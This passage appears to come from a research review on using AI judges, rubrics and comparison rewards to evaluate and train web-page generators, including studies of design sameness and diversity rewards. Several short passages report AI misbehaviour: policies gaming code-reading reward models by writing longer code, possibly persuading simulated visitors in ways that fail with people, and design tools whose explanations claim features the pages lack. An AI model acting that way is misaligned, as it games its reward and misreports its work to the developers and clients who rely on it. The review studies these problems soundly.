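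The judge always received the request and both sites' code. In some tests it also received a screenshot of each landing page, or the screenshot and a recording of an agent using the site for up to 30 actions. It had no fixed rubric and simply compared the two sites, so these results concern the evidence a judge sees and not the criteria it applies. Chi and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with the votes was:

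| What the judge received | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a recording | 69.1% |

Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no statistically significant difference between any of the versions. It did well with code alone, and Chi and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of pictures.

How much the recording helped also depended on the kind of site. Across four judging set-ups, it added an average of 2.8 points for simulations and 1.7 for games, compared with code and a screenshot. Chi and colleagues made 28 comparisons by category, and the recording clearly helped in 14, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 13. It probably helps less with a landing page, because a screenshot already shows most of what the page offers.

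The best recordings came from an agent that looked at the result of each action before choosing the next. Planning all the actions in advance or clicking at random used fewer resources but generally helped less. In a separate experiment on games, a reward model without access to the code predicted 64.4% of votes from the opening frame, 67.8% from the first four frames and 69.3% from 26 frames. Sharper screenshots made almost no difference.

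Chi and colleagues also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier votes, starting from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Adding recordings raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%. They also report an accuracy of 70.8%, probably because they trained versions on different amounts of code. A version given only recordings reached 69.0%, close to the 69.7% for one given the full code.

Only part of the remaining 30% should be counted as error. Without a rubric, *WebDevJudge*'s annotators matched the original users' votes only 77% of the time, excluding ties. Those were different pages, but the result suggests that people aren't much better than these judges at predicting a stranger's vote.

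The agent helped more in judging whether a feature works, which is less a matter of taste. Chi and colleagues collected 412 requirements for games, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, and people checked which ones worked. A judge that could play the game recognized 71.1% of the broken requirements, compared with 63.0% for one that could only inspect the code. They did about equally well on working requirements (92.1% and 91.0%). An agent fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts when it could test its repairs by playing, and 55.4% when it could only check the code.

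### Training on predicted votes

Predicted votes are a useful reward only if training on them produces better pages. Chi and colleagues tested this by training the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on about 14,000 requests, using the reward model that was given only recordings. They left out games because, to save money, they had a program click at random, which rarely gets far in a game. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward model that was given only code. Both rewards gave a fixed penalty to any site that failed to build or render.

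The policy trained on recordings failed to build a site 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the policy trained on code. It also wrote 35.7% less code. Reward models that take code as input tend to give longer code higher scores, so a policy can raise its score by writing more. A reward model without access to the code can't reward its length directly.

The policy trained on recordings also gained 6.7 percentage points in win rate against the starting model. This result comes closest to showing that people would prefer the trained model's pages, but no people took part. Although the reward was learned from people's votes, an internal judge made the comparisons, using automatically generated rubrics that Chi and colleagues had calibrated to Arena's data and leaderboard. The judge compared only sites that built and rendered.

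Chi and colleagues describe the two trained models' sites as comparable in quality. The clearest advantages of training on recordings are therefore fewer failed builds and less code, both of which a program can count.

### Why another benchmark reports 85%

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its scores favored the same site as people did in 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%).

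This benchmark scores each site individually against written criteria, unlike the judges in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. An agent explores the site as a software tester would, while a program tracks which parts of the code have run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another model suggests what to try next. Separate judges then score the site's looks, its usability and how well it meets the request, each of which counts for a third of the overall score. To score how well the site meets the request, they use a list of yes/no criteria specific to that request, about 14 on average.

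The method may well be better, but the two percentages don't show it, because they measure agreement with different things. The votes in *WebCraftBench* came from a copy of Code Arena inside Tencent, the company where most of the researchers work. To remove careless votes, six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. Two more people then checked a random fifth of the votes.

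When reviewers correct users' votes, they remove mistakes but can also remove differences in taste, since a user may honestly prefer a site that a reviewer considers worse. Corrected votes are also easier for a judge to predict, because the judge can often find the same faults that reviewers point to. If a judge matches 70 of 100 original votes and reviewers overturn 15 of the other 30, agreement rises to 85% although the judge hasn't changed. The shared rubric in *WebDevJudge* likewise made people's verdicts more alike.

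Corrected votes may be better for catching defective pages, but a developer who wants to know what visitors like needs the original votes, even though they are noisier.

The other complication is that close pairs are harder. Liu and colleagues grouped their pairs by the difference between the two sites' scores, measured relative to the spread of scores:

| Difference in score | Pairs | Agreement with people |
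|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

If 80% of the pairs had been in the top row, with the rest spread as they are here, overall agreement would have been about 77%. The same judge can therefore have quite different agreement figures on two datasets just because one has more close pairs.

The top row is the most relevant to training because pages in the same GRPO group are often close in quality. But its 73.8% is based on only 65 pairs, so the margin of error is about ±11 points.

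Among pairs whose scores differed by 0.75 or more, the scores and human preferences disagreed only once. In that pair, the plainer site worked and scored higher, but the person preferred the more polished one, which crashed when someone used its main feature. Looks count for a third of the score, and this person evidently gave them more weight.

### Meeting the criteria and being preferred

A judge can apply a rubric just as people would and still fail to predict which page they prefer. *LiveEvalBench*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), reports high agreement on the criteria alone. Three annotators and an agent that operated each page in a browser checked 70 generated web projects against the same criteria. The agent's verdicts matched the annotators' majority verdict 85.7% of the time, with agreement of 88.7% on visual quality, 83.0% on interaction and 85.6% on criteria written for the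 particular request.

The 85.3% in *WebCraftBench* measures something different from these figures, although the numbers are similar. Wang and colleagues asked whether a page met each criterion, not whether people preferred it to another page. The two can conflict, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, where training produced answers that met more of the rubric but lost to the original model's answers when the judges didn't have the rubric.

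Agreement was much lower in *Cookie-Bench*, where Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared an automated evaluator, Cookie, with people's preferences. Cookie loads a page and gives provisional scores based on a screenshot. It then uses the page while recording video, and afterwards gives final scores for function and aesthetics. It has no checklist for individual requests, because Yang and colleagues think that adding up equally weighted items hides how serious each failure is.

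People evaluated 528 sites that four models had made for 132 requests. They scored function and aesthetics against short lists of yes/no items, and ranked the sites overall. Yang and colleagues then turned all the scores and rankings into pairwise preferences:

| What Cookie had to work with | Function | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code only | 29.5% | 52.0% | 53.8% |
| The full process | 52.9% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

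The 61.6% isn't directly comparable with the 69.1% in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, which excluded ties. Here, Cookie had to match people's ties as well as their choices. People scoring sites against a short list will often give two sites the same total, but Cookie's continuous scores will rarely be equal. This probably lowers the figures for function and aesthetics especially.

Seeing and using the page improved agreement about its looks by only 2.6 points over reading the code, while agreement about its function rose by more than 23 points. Overall agreement fell to 40.6% when Cookie scored the page after each step instead of at the end.

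In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues found that it was easier for people to say which site was better than to score a single site. That may be another reason agreement was highest on the overall ranking.

### Agreement before and after a debate

Measured human agreement can depend on how people reached their verdicts. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers used the websites of banks and fashion retailers. A model then recommended improvements, and three human experts decided whether each of 43 recommendations was useful.

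The first judge, GPT-5.4, was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence asking for conservative judgments raised its kappa with the experts' majority from 0.40 to 0.48. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.72, which Chowdhury and colleagues treat as the ceiling.

However, the experts reached 0.72 only after a debate, which changed nine labels. When they first worked independently, their agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judges fall well short of the experts' agreement after the debate but seem to exceed their agreement before it. The second comparison favors the judges, though, because the majority of three people is a steadier target than one person's opinion.

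The sample is also small. If half the agreement would occur by chance, the improvement from 0.48 to 0.59 amounts to two or three verdicts. The experts were doctoral students who had worked on engineering teams, so their verdicts may differ from those of professional designers.

### Rankings can match when pairs don't

Many benchmarks are meant to rank models, and a judge can do that well even if it misjudges many individual pages. *ArtifactsBench*, which supplied the tasks used to test ReLook, is one of these benchmarks. According to Yang and colleagues, a model uses a detailed checklist to score three screenshots taken around a scripted interaction. The full benchmark has 1,825 tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out in a model's average.

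Suppose two models each design pages for 100 requests. People prefer the first model's page 60 times, and so does the judge, but the judge's choices are unrelated to theirs:

| | People prefer the first model | People prefer the second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers the first model** | 36 | 24 |
| **Judge prefers the second model** | 24 | 16 |

The judge and the people rank the models identically and produce the same win rate, but they agree on only 36 + 16 = 52 of the 100 pairs, barely more than the 50 expected from coin flips. With these win rates, agreement could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

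Such a judge is good enough for a developer choosing between models, but it would be nearly useless as a reward because GRPO reinforces individual pages based on the judge's scores.

*WebCraftBench*'s ranking of 17 models has a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's. Looks and usability have a correlation of 0.85 across those models, but only 0.36 across individual sites. Models that make attractive sites usually make usable ones too, but an individual attractive site may still be hard to use. A reward for looks and a reward for usability could therefore rank the models similarly but favor different pages within a training group.

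The same caution applies to Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), in which 68 professional designers cast 4,311 votes on designs for 33 client briefs, without knowing who had made each design. Contra Labs also scored the designs on a critique rubric with 35 dimensions. Across models, the rubric scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the designers' ratings.

Some of the designers' results, expressed as Elo ratings (a scale borrowed from chess), show how much the entries differed:

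| Entry | Elo rating | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Gestalt, an unreleased system | 1931 | 90% |
| Human designers' reference work | 1739 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 12% |

When results range from 12% to 90%, a rubric can achieve a high correlation mostly by distinguishing strong models from weak ones. On the usual Elo scale, the 22-point gap between the two Claude models means that designers would prefer Fable 5.2's design about 53% of the time, so knowing the ranking barely helps predict a single vote. Using a rubric as a reward is harder still because it has to distinguish between several designs by the same model, and the correlation of 0.94 doesn't measure how well it does that.

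Contra Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. The briefs come from Contra's marketplace for creative work, the voters come from Contra Labs' network, and the benchmark's site invites companies to become partners. Blind voting prevents designers from favoring a model by name, but it doesn't make the choice of briefs, designers or rubric independent.

### What visitors do

The accounting app's client probably cares more about how many visitors sign up than about the opinions people express by voting. A/B tests measure sign-ups directly by comparing what visitors do on different versions of a page.

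*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the winners of 330 such tests from screenshots. The model voted 16 to 20 times on each pair, with the order of the pages balanced. Its agreement with the results was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.14).

Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because the new version won 76% of the tests in this collection. Companies tend to publicize their successes.

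When Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44% of the results weren't statistically significant, so many of the recorded winners were also doubtful. On the significant results alone, the judge's kappa was 0.11, which is within the margin of error of zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, did no better than Flash on the tests both judged.

People did no better either. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, predicted the winners of 50 tests with significant results:

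| Judges | Kappa with each other | Kappa with the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 159 tests | 0.74 | 0.21 and 0.18 |
| Fifteen practitioners, 50 tests | 0.53 | −0.03 |

The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote did no better, getting 24 of the 50 tests right. Yet they agreed with one another much more than the designers in *DesignPref* did. Dooskin attributes this agreement to shared professional beliefs about what ought to work, which models may have learned from the same sources. Because their errors were similar, the 15 practitioners provided about as much information as two independent people.

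If this holds more widely, developers could build a rubric from expert opinion, find that experts and judges apply it consistently, and train a model on it without increasing sign-ups. But with only 50 tests, the practitioners' true kappa could plausibly be as high as 0.17. They also specialized in testing and may not have been designers. And companies usually test two versions that both seem reasonable, so we can learn little from these results about obvious faults, such as a sign-up button that nobody can find.

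Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells automated website testing, and declares the conflict of interest. The conflict matters more for one positive finding than for the negative findings, which don't help the company. When the judge predicted only if its votes were lopsided enough, it covered 49% of the tests, and its kappa on the significant ones rose to 0.31. A follow-up on other tests, using only unanimous votes, gave a kappa of −0.10, but it included just 33 predictions, too few to settle whether the finding holds.

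Bougie and colleagues report more encouraging results on 300 pairs with known A/B winners. GPT-5 was right 61.9% of the time (a kappa of about 0.24), averaged over both presentation orders. Their trained model was right 74.3% of the time, and it picked the winner in both orders for 44.3% of pairs, compared with 31.1% for GPT-5. Screenshots may therefore contain more information about visitors' behavior than general-purpose judges can extract. The benchmark includes experts' explanations of the winners, so it may favor tests whose results make sense in hindsight.

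The same approach did somewhat better at predicting designers' opinions. On pairs of app screens that designers had rated, Bougie and colleagues' model chose the better one 79.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5. The results show that a model that predicts either opinion or behavior well still has to be tested on the other, but the two sets of pairs differ in too many ways to show that opinion is easier to predict.

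Simulated visitors offer another way to predict behavior. *AgentA/B*, a 2025 system for running A/B tests with language-model agents, had 1,000 agents shop on a site with different designs for its product filters. A parallel experiment included 2 million people. The people searched more and looked at more products than the agents did, but both groups bought at a similar rate, and the difference between the designs went in the same direction for both.

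One matching direction is weak evidence, because a coin flip would match half the time. But the approach suggests that the share of simulated visitors who sign up could serve as a reward for the landing page. That would be closer to the client's goal than a judge's opinion of the headline, as long as the policy didn't learn to persuade simulated visitors in ways that fail with people.

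## Do designs that pass the rubric all look alike?

Suppose a thousand small businesses ask the same model for a landing page, and they all get the same layout with a different name at the top. If the text is readable, the spacing is consistent and the sign-up button is visible, all thousand pages can get full marks. The judge grades each page by itself, so it misses the repetition, which is visible only when the pages are compared.

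Training can produce this sameness from a very small preference. *DiverseGRPO* (2025), which concerns image generation, gives the argument. Sort the policy's outputs into styles, and let w be the share of outputs in each style and r their average reward:

**expected reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₖrₖ**

If one style averages a reward of 0.90 and another 0.88, an even mix averages 0.89, so the policy maximizes its reward by using only the first style. GRPO ignores the size of such gaps, so when a group is split between the two styles, it discourages the second as strongly as if it had scored 0.10. Penalizing drift from the starting model works against this. Small gaps are probably common, since reward models typically favor certain styles, compositions and color schemes, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

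### Fifteen models and 160 briefs

Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026), in *Design Creativity Bench*, measured how much generated interfaces repeat one another. They wrote 80 tasks, each as a pair of briefs with the same goal and type of screen but a different business and content. One brief asks for a mortgage application form for a company called Hearthline. The briefs leave the visual style and the layout open. Fifteen models made a page for each of the 160 briefs, as did human designers, and the study compared them on three measures:

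- **Originality:** how much a model's page differs from the pages that other companies' models made for the same brief.
- **Creative range:** how much a model's two pages for a pair of briefs differ from each other.
- **Appropriateness:** the share of the brief's yes/no criteria that the page meets.

The first two are averages of 1 − S, where S is the similarity of two pages on a scale from 0 to 1.

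| Measure | Average of the models | Lowest and highest model | Human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.592 | 0.547 and 0.646 | 0.764 |
| Creative range | 0.581 | 0.472 and 0.634 | 0.902 |
| Appropriateness | 97.2% | 93.4% and 99.2% | 98.0% |

The mortgage brief has 18 criteria, such as whether the page shows the purchase price as $420,000 and whether any loan amount equals the price minus the down payment. None concerns style, so a page can pass them all and look like any other form.

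A model can have a recognizable style and still produce designs that resemble each other. GPT-6 Astra was the most original of the fifteen models but had the narrowest creative range. Across the models, the rankings for originality and range were unrelated (a correlation of −0.13). Pages that one model designed for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811 on average, so the models vary their designs when the task changes. They vary them much less when only the business changes.

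Rusia and colleagues also compute an overall score that weights originality nine times as heavily as creative range. They reason that a client wants a page unlike the typical AI-made page, and that the same model makes both pages only about 10% of the time, an estimate based on one service's usage figures. If a single model made most of the world's pages, creative range would matter more, and GPT-6 Astra might no longer rank first.

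High originality means little if the pages are poor, because a page with missing parts also looks different from competent ones. Among 18 further models, Seed 1.6 Flash had an originality of 0.810, above the human figure, but its pages met only 73.7% of the criteria.

### Measuring how alike two pages are

The similarity score takes four steps:

1. A program divides each rendered page into segments, such as a navigation bar or a table.
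2. Two image models turn each segment into a list of numbers. An extra layer, trained on edited pages, makes those numbers respond to changes in structure and largely ignore changes in wording, spacing and color.
3. An algorithm matches segments on one page with similar segments on the other, or leaves them unmatched. Large segments and those visible without scrolling count for more.
4. A formula adds a separate comparison of the two color schemes:

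**S = 0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × color similarity**

Two pages with identical layouts and completely different colors would therefore score 0.9. The measure detects repeated layouts much better than repeated palettes or typefaces.

To check the measure, three reviewers looked at 100 cases, each with two pairs of designs, and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. On the 80 cases with a clear result, the measure matched the reviewers' choice 82.5% of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other 85.0% of the time. Grok 4.6, used as a judge, did better, at 88.5%.

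Rusia and colleagues rejected Grok because of a second test. They edited pages in three steps, each moving a page closer to a reference or further from its original, and checked that similarity rose or fell accordingly at every step. Their measure passed on all 18 sequences and Grok passed on 15. The test matters because originality and creative range are averages, so they depend on the size of each score as well as the order.

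The choice is reasonable, but the test favored their measure because they had selected its settings using the same sequences and the same reviewers' choices. Better evidence comes from another 100 pairs they hadn't used for this, each of which reviewers had labeled as two distinct designs or a rehash. The measure would rank a random rehash as more alike than a random distinct pair about 85% of the time.

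### Were the human designs a fair comparison?

The human designers could browse public design collections, and they adapted published work to fit the briefs, as many designers do. The models had no such references. Two human pages may therefore differ largely because their designers started from different sources.

The human figures also measure something slightly different. The 0.764 for originality compares human pages with models' pages, so it doesn't measure how much designers differ from one another on the same brief. The 0.902 for creative range compares two human pages that may come from different people, while a model's two pages come from the same model. This score is even higher than the 0.811 for one model working on unrelated tasks, but a single designer working on both briefs might score much lower.

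All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design, and one of the collections the designers used was Kombai's own. Still, the finding that models change their designs little from one business to another doesn't depend on the human pages.

### Explanations that don't match the page

Many design tools also explain their choices, which can make a standard layout sound tailored to the client. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) checked these explanations against the actual pages for 120 interfaces that five tools made for 24 tasks. They listed every concrete statement in the explanations, such as a promised three-column grid or tabs that work from the keyboard. Two evaluators then gave each statement full, half or no credit for how well the page matched it.

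The average was 0.75, falling to 0.66 on tasks about interaction. Imteyaz and colleagues describe this as roughly a quarter of the stated reasoning not being implemented, though the share missing entirely may be smaller because the average includes half credits. A judge that grades originality should look at the page and ignore the explanation.

Imteyaz and colleagues also report that the five tools' pages converged in appearance and layout, but the evidence for this is weaker. The average layout distance between each pair of tools ranged from 0.181 to 0.211, and they treat that narrow range as a sign of convergence. It shows only that every pair was about equally far apart. Without human-made pages for comparison, we can't tell whether a distance of 0.2 is small.

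### What causes the sameness?

Websites were becoming more alike before language models began writing them. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which layout differences fell by more than 30% after 2007, largely because developers adopted shared libraries such as Bootstrap. Models may have learned these similar layouts from their training data.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity of models' written answers to pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions after successive later stages of training. The answers were already very similar after fine-tuning on examples, before any reward was used, and the remaining stages made them only slightly more similar.

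In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that included a metaphor calling time a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still chose a river in 48% of its responses. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only after the set included five to seven copies of that example. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens a model's existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones.

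Reinforcement learning can still make a model's outputs less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) built a model that solved database problems in five styles, then trained it with GRPO. Afterward, most of its answers were in one style. A different penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved much more of the variety.

Neither study used rubrics or web pages. Rusia and colleagues tested finished models, so the sameness they found could come from any stage of training. They also used default settings and didn't ask for variety. Fine-tuning on pages generated by stronger models, as in AesCoder, could also cause sameness by passing on those models' tendencies.

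An experiment like the one with database problems could separate these causes. It would start with a model that makes landing pages in five known styles of similar quality, and train copies of it in different ways:

| Training | What sameness afterward would point to |
|---|---|
| None | Pretraining, earlier training or the prompt |
| More fine-tuning on all five styles | Further training of any kind |
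| GRPO with fixed checks only | Reinforcement learning in general |
| GRPO with a rubric reward | The rubric or its judge, if variety falls further than with fixed checks |

Every copy would need the same briefs and sampling settings, and each would need several training runs. The comparison should include only pages of similar quality, because broken pages look varied. Repeating the last row with another judge would show whether a different style survives. If it does, that would suggest that the surviving style depends on the judge's taste.

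### Grading originality

The most direct way to keep designs from looking alike is to grade them on originality. In Anthropic's design system, this criterion required evidence of deliberate choices. Designs failed if they used unmodified stock components or showed signs of AI generation, such as purple gradients over white cards. In one run, the system had produced a polished dark page for a museum website by the ninth version. The tenth version replaced it with a 3D room with doorways leading from gallery to gallery.

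However, the criteria included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and this wording pushed the designs toward a different shared look. These are one engineer's observations of prompted revisions, so they don't show what would happen if the criteria were used as a training reward.

A criterion that names clichés also goes out of date. In December 2025, *Frontend Design*, a set of Anthropic instructions for Claude, ruled out purple gradients on white and overused typefaces such as Inter. By June 2026, it listed three other looks as typical of AI, including a cream background with a serif headline and a terracotta accent. The September version, *frontend-design skill*, lists five groups of habits and notes that the terracotta is often close to a color Anthropic uses for Claude.

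These lists don't prove that banning one look caused the next. But a policy trained against a fixed list could pass by adopting any look that isn't on it, and then give that look to all thousand businesses. The September instructions also tell Claude to revise a plan that resembles what it would produce for any similar page. A judge could apply this kind of relative test in training if the developer showed it some of the policy's recent pages for other clients.

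### Rewarding variety within a group

GRPO already produces several pages for each brief, so a program can compare them. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version of GRPO with this reward:

**reward = quality × diversity × deviation**

Diversity is scored for each output, and deviation, which is optional, measures its difference from a reference set. Suppose a group has three nearly identical landing pages and one that differs from each of them by 0.6. If diversity is a page's average distance from the other three, and the developer leaves out deviation, the results are:

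| Page | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three similar pages | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| The different page | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

The new reward reverses the direction of training. But even if the different page had a quality of only 0.4, its reward of 0.24 would still be the highest in the group, so a developer would also need to set a minimum quality.

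The variety score also has to differ between pages. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one earlier method that gives every output in a group the same diversity reward, which GRPO would cancel out.

Each group contains designs for only one brief, so a policy could produce variety within every group by learning four good styles, yet offer the same four to an accountant and a dentist. The deviation term could help if the reference set contained pages for other businesses.

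Most of the available results come from writing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) combines a quality reward with a judge's assessment of variety in genre, style and tone. *RISE-RL* (2026) gives the policy guidance on particular rubric criteria, then removes it later in training so that the policy explores by itself. It reports a 5.8% gain in the diversity of creative writing.

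### Varying the brief

A developer can also choose a different design direction for each page before the model starts. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had a model compare real or synthetic web pages and list the features that differed between them. A program then sampled combinations of those features, and another model built pages from the combinations.

They made ten pages for each of 100 briefs and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pages a set contains, regardless of their quality. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5's ten pages scored about 2.4. Features sampled from simple synthetic pages raised this to 4.1, and features from more realistic pages raised it to 3.5. For Kimi K2.6, features from the realistic pages barely raised the score, from 3.15 to 3.24.

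Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, tested a similar idea at Google Labs. Their agent first proposes three themes, labeled safe, premium and experimental, and gives each a weight for how typical it is. A program then picks one:

**chance of picking a theme = weight^(1/τ) / sum of weight^(1/τ) over the three themes**

With weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, a temperature τ of 1 picks the experimental theme 10% of the time, and a temperature of 2 picks it 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues made five pages for each of 83 short briefs, on both mobile and desktop, and had a model compare them with ordinary pages:

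| Temperature | Themes used in five tries | Screenshot similarity | Judge preferred the sampled theme | Judge preferred the ordinary page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 1.00 | 0.68 | not applicable | not applicable |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.66 | 33.6% | 41.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.59 | 0.61 | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| 1.5 | 2.84 | 0.58 | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.87 | 0.54 | 38.8% | 35.3% |
| 5.0 | 2.94 | 0.54 | 35.1% | 38.8% |

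Sampling clearly increased variety, but the judge preferred the ordinary pages at four of the five temperatures. At its best setting, sampling only the images did better, winning 42.8% of comparisons and losing 32.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then sampled both themes and images in a randomized trial covering 3.39 million tasks. Users asked for corrections in 38.1% of conversations with sampling and 37.9% without it, and they exported designs about as often in both groups. Sampling reduced negative ratings by an estimated 14.6%, but the margin of error included no change. Pages took slightly longer to produce with sampling, and server errors rose a little.

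The trial doesn't show whether variety is worth having. It used temperatures of 1.5 for themes and 2 for images, and in earlier tests at those temperatures the judge preferred the ordinary pages. Users also rated their own pages, so the ratings may not reflect how a client would feel on finding that a competitor has the same design.

These systems vary the design without training the model, but a developer could use the same idea in training. Each GRPO group would get one sampled design direction, and the rubric would include a criterion for following it. A dark page's reward would then be compared only with those of other dark pages, so the judge's slight preference for pale pages couldn't eliminate dark designs.

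### When looking alike is useful

Familiar pages may be easier to use. Someone who has signed up for other apps will probably look for the button near the top and the prices in a table. Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether a particular similarity is harmful or useful.

The human designs in Rusia and colleagues' study differed from one another more than the models' designs did and still met 98.0% of the criteria, so variety didn't require leaving out content or controls. But those criteria only test whether a control is present, not how quickly people find it.

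For the accounting app, a rubric could require the sign-up button and prices to be where visitors expect them, and grade originality only on images, typefaces and wording. A page that did well on this rubric would still score low for originality on Rusia and colleagues' measure, because 90% of that score depends on layout.

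## Would comparisons or designers' own corrections make a better reward?

A judge that grades one page at a time misses repetition across pages, and *WebDevJudge* found that judges also matched people's choices less often this way than when they compared two pages. A developer might therefore get a better reward by asking the judge which of two pages is better. Each page could be compared with the policy's other pages or with a fixed set of good examples. Another option is to train on the changes designers would make, or on rubrics fitted to people's choices.

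### Comparing the pages in a group

The Group Arena Reward, which *Every Activation Boosted* describes for writing and other subjective tasks, works like a round-robin tournament. Every response to a prompt meets every other one, a reward model judges each pair, and the combined results become the reward. Motwani and colleagues use the share of opponents beaten, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*:

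**reward = wins / (group size − 1)**

Suppose page A beats the other three landing pages from the first example, B beats C and D, and C beats D:

| Page | Wins | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Page D, which has no visible sign-up button, now comes last. It outscored the ugly page C under the rubric because of the developer's weights. The judge's comparisons imply better weights, but the developer can't read or edit them.

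A group of N pages contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four pages and 28 for eight. With eight pages, judging each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second page takes 56 calls. Giving each page one overall score takes eight.

Win shares always average one half, so they also can't show whether the pages are getting better. Four excellent pages would produce the same table as four terrible ones ranked in the same order. A developer needs a separate test, such as comparing the current policy's pages with the starting model's.

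GRPO already makes pointwise scores relative by subtracting the group mean. The tournament adds a judge that sees both pages before it decides. *ArenaRL* argues that this matters more as the policy improves, because its outputs become similar and their pointwise scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In one group, repeated scores for the same output varied about as much as scores for different outputs, and GRPO then magnifies that noise.

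Ranking can also magnify noise. ArenaRL converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards, so the top-ranked of eight outputs always has an advantage of 1.53 and the lowest-ranked −1.53, even if all eight are equally good and their order is due to chance.

In ArenaRL's experiments, tournaments still did much better than pointwise scores. An 8-billion-parameter model planned trips, and two judges compared its plans with those of strong commercial models. It won 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning, 16.4% after GRPO with pointwise scores and 41.8% after ArenaRL. On writing benchmarks, the average scores were 72.2, 73.6 and 80.3, in the same order. Both rewards used the same judge models and rubrics, but the pointwise judge received only the final answer, and the comparing judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. The travel test also graded the reasoning, so part of the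 gap in travel results may come from what each judge received.

### Tournaments with fewer matches

A full round robin is expensive, so *ArenaRL* tried shorter tournaments with groups of eight travel plans:

| Tournament | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan against one reference plan | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
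| Full round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

For the seeded knockout, the policy writes one plan by choosing the most likely token at every step. The judge compares the other seven plans with it to produce a rough ranking. A knockout then pairs the strongest with the weakest, so two good plans are unlikely to meet in the first round. This method did nearly as well as the round robin and used half as many comparisons.

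*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports an even better result on long written answers. Pointwise rewards led to an average score of 38.98, and a full round robin led to 46.25. Repeated rounds of small groups scored about six points higher than the round robin and needed 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new output with three that have already finished. Because some outputs face harder opponents, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results instead of counting wins.

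The closest test to interface design is *Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a policy expands a short request into a detailed prompt for an image generator. The judge scores all the images for a request together in one grid, with separate calls for lighting, composition, layout and detail. It then repeats the process with the images shuffled. Scoring eight images in two orders takes 8 calls, compared with 32 for scoring each image separately and 112 for comparing every pair.

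They trained the same model with the same rubric both ways:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Images scored separately | Images scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark score | 61.52 | 61.36 | 62.17 |
| Aesthetics | 63.34 | 62.80 | 64.50 |
| Reward's agreement with human choices | not applicable | 50.9% | 59.1% |

Training on the separate scores didn't help, which is unsurprising because they agreed with people barely more often than a coin flip would. Scoring the images together helped, but the overall gain was only 0.65 points. Layout, the quality most relevant to web pages, improved only slightly and fluctuated during training. A grid may also suit single images better than long pages, whose text could become too small to read.

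### A pool of hand-rated paintings

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a project that used a fixed set of opponents. Surya Narreddi, a designer, and Cameron Franz trained a 35-billion-parameter model to paint watercolor flowers by writing JavaScript. A browser ran the code, and GRPO used the grades of the resulting pictures. This is one practitioner's account, without a controlled experiment.

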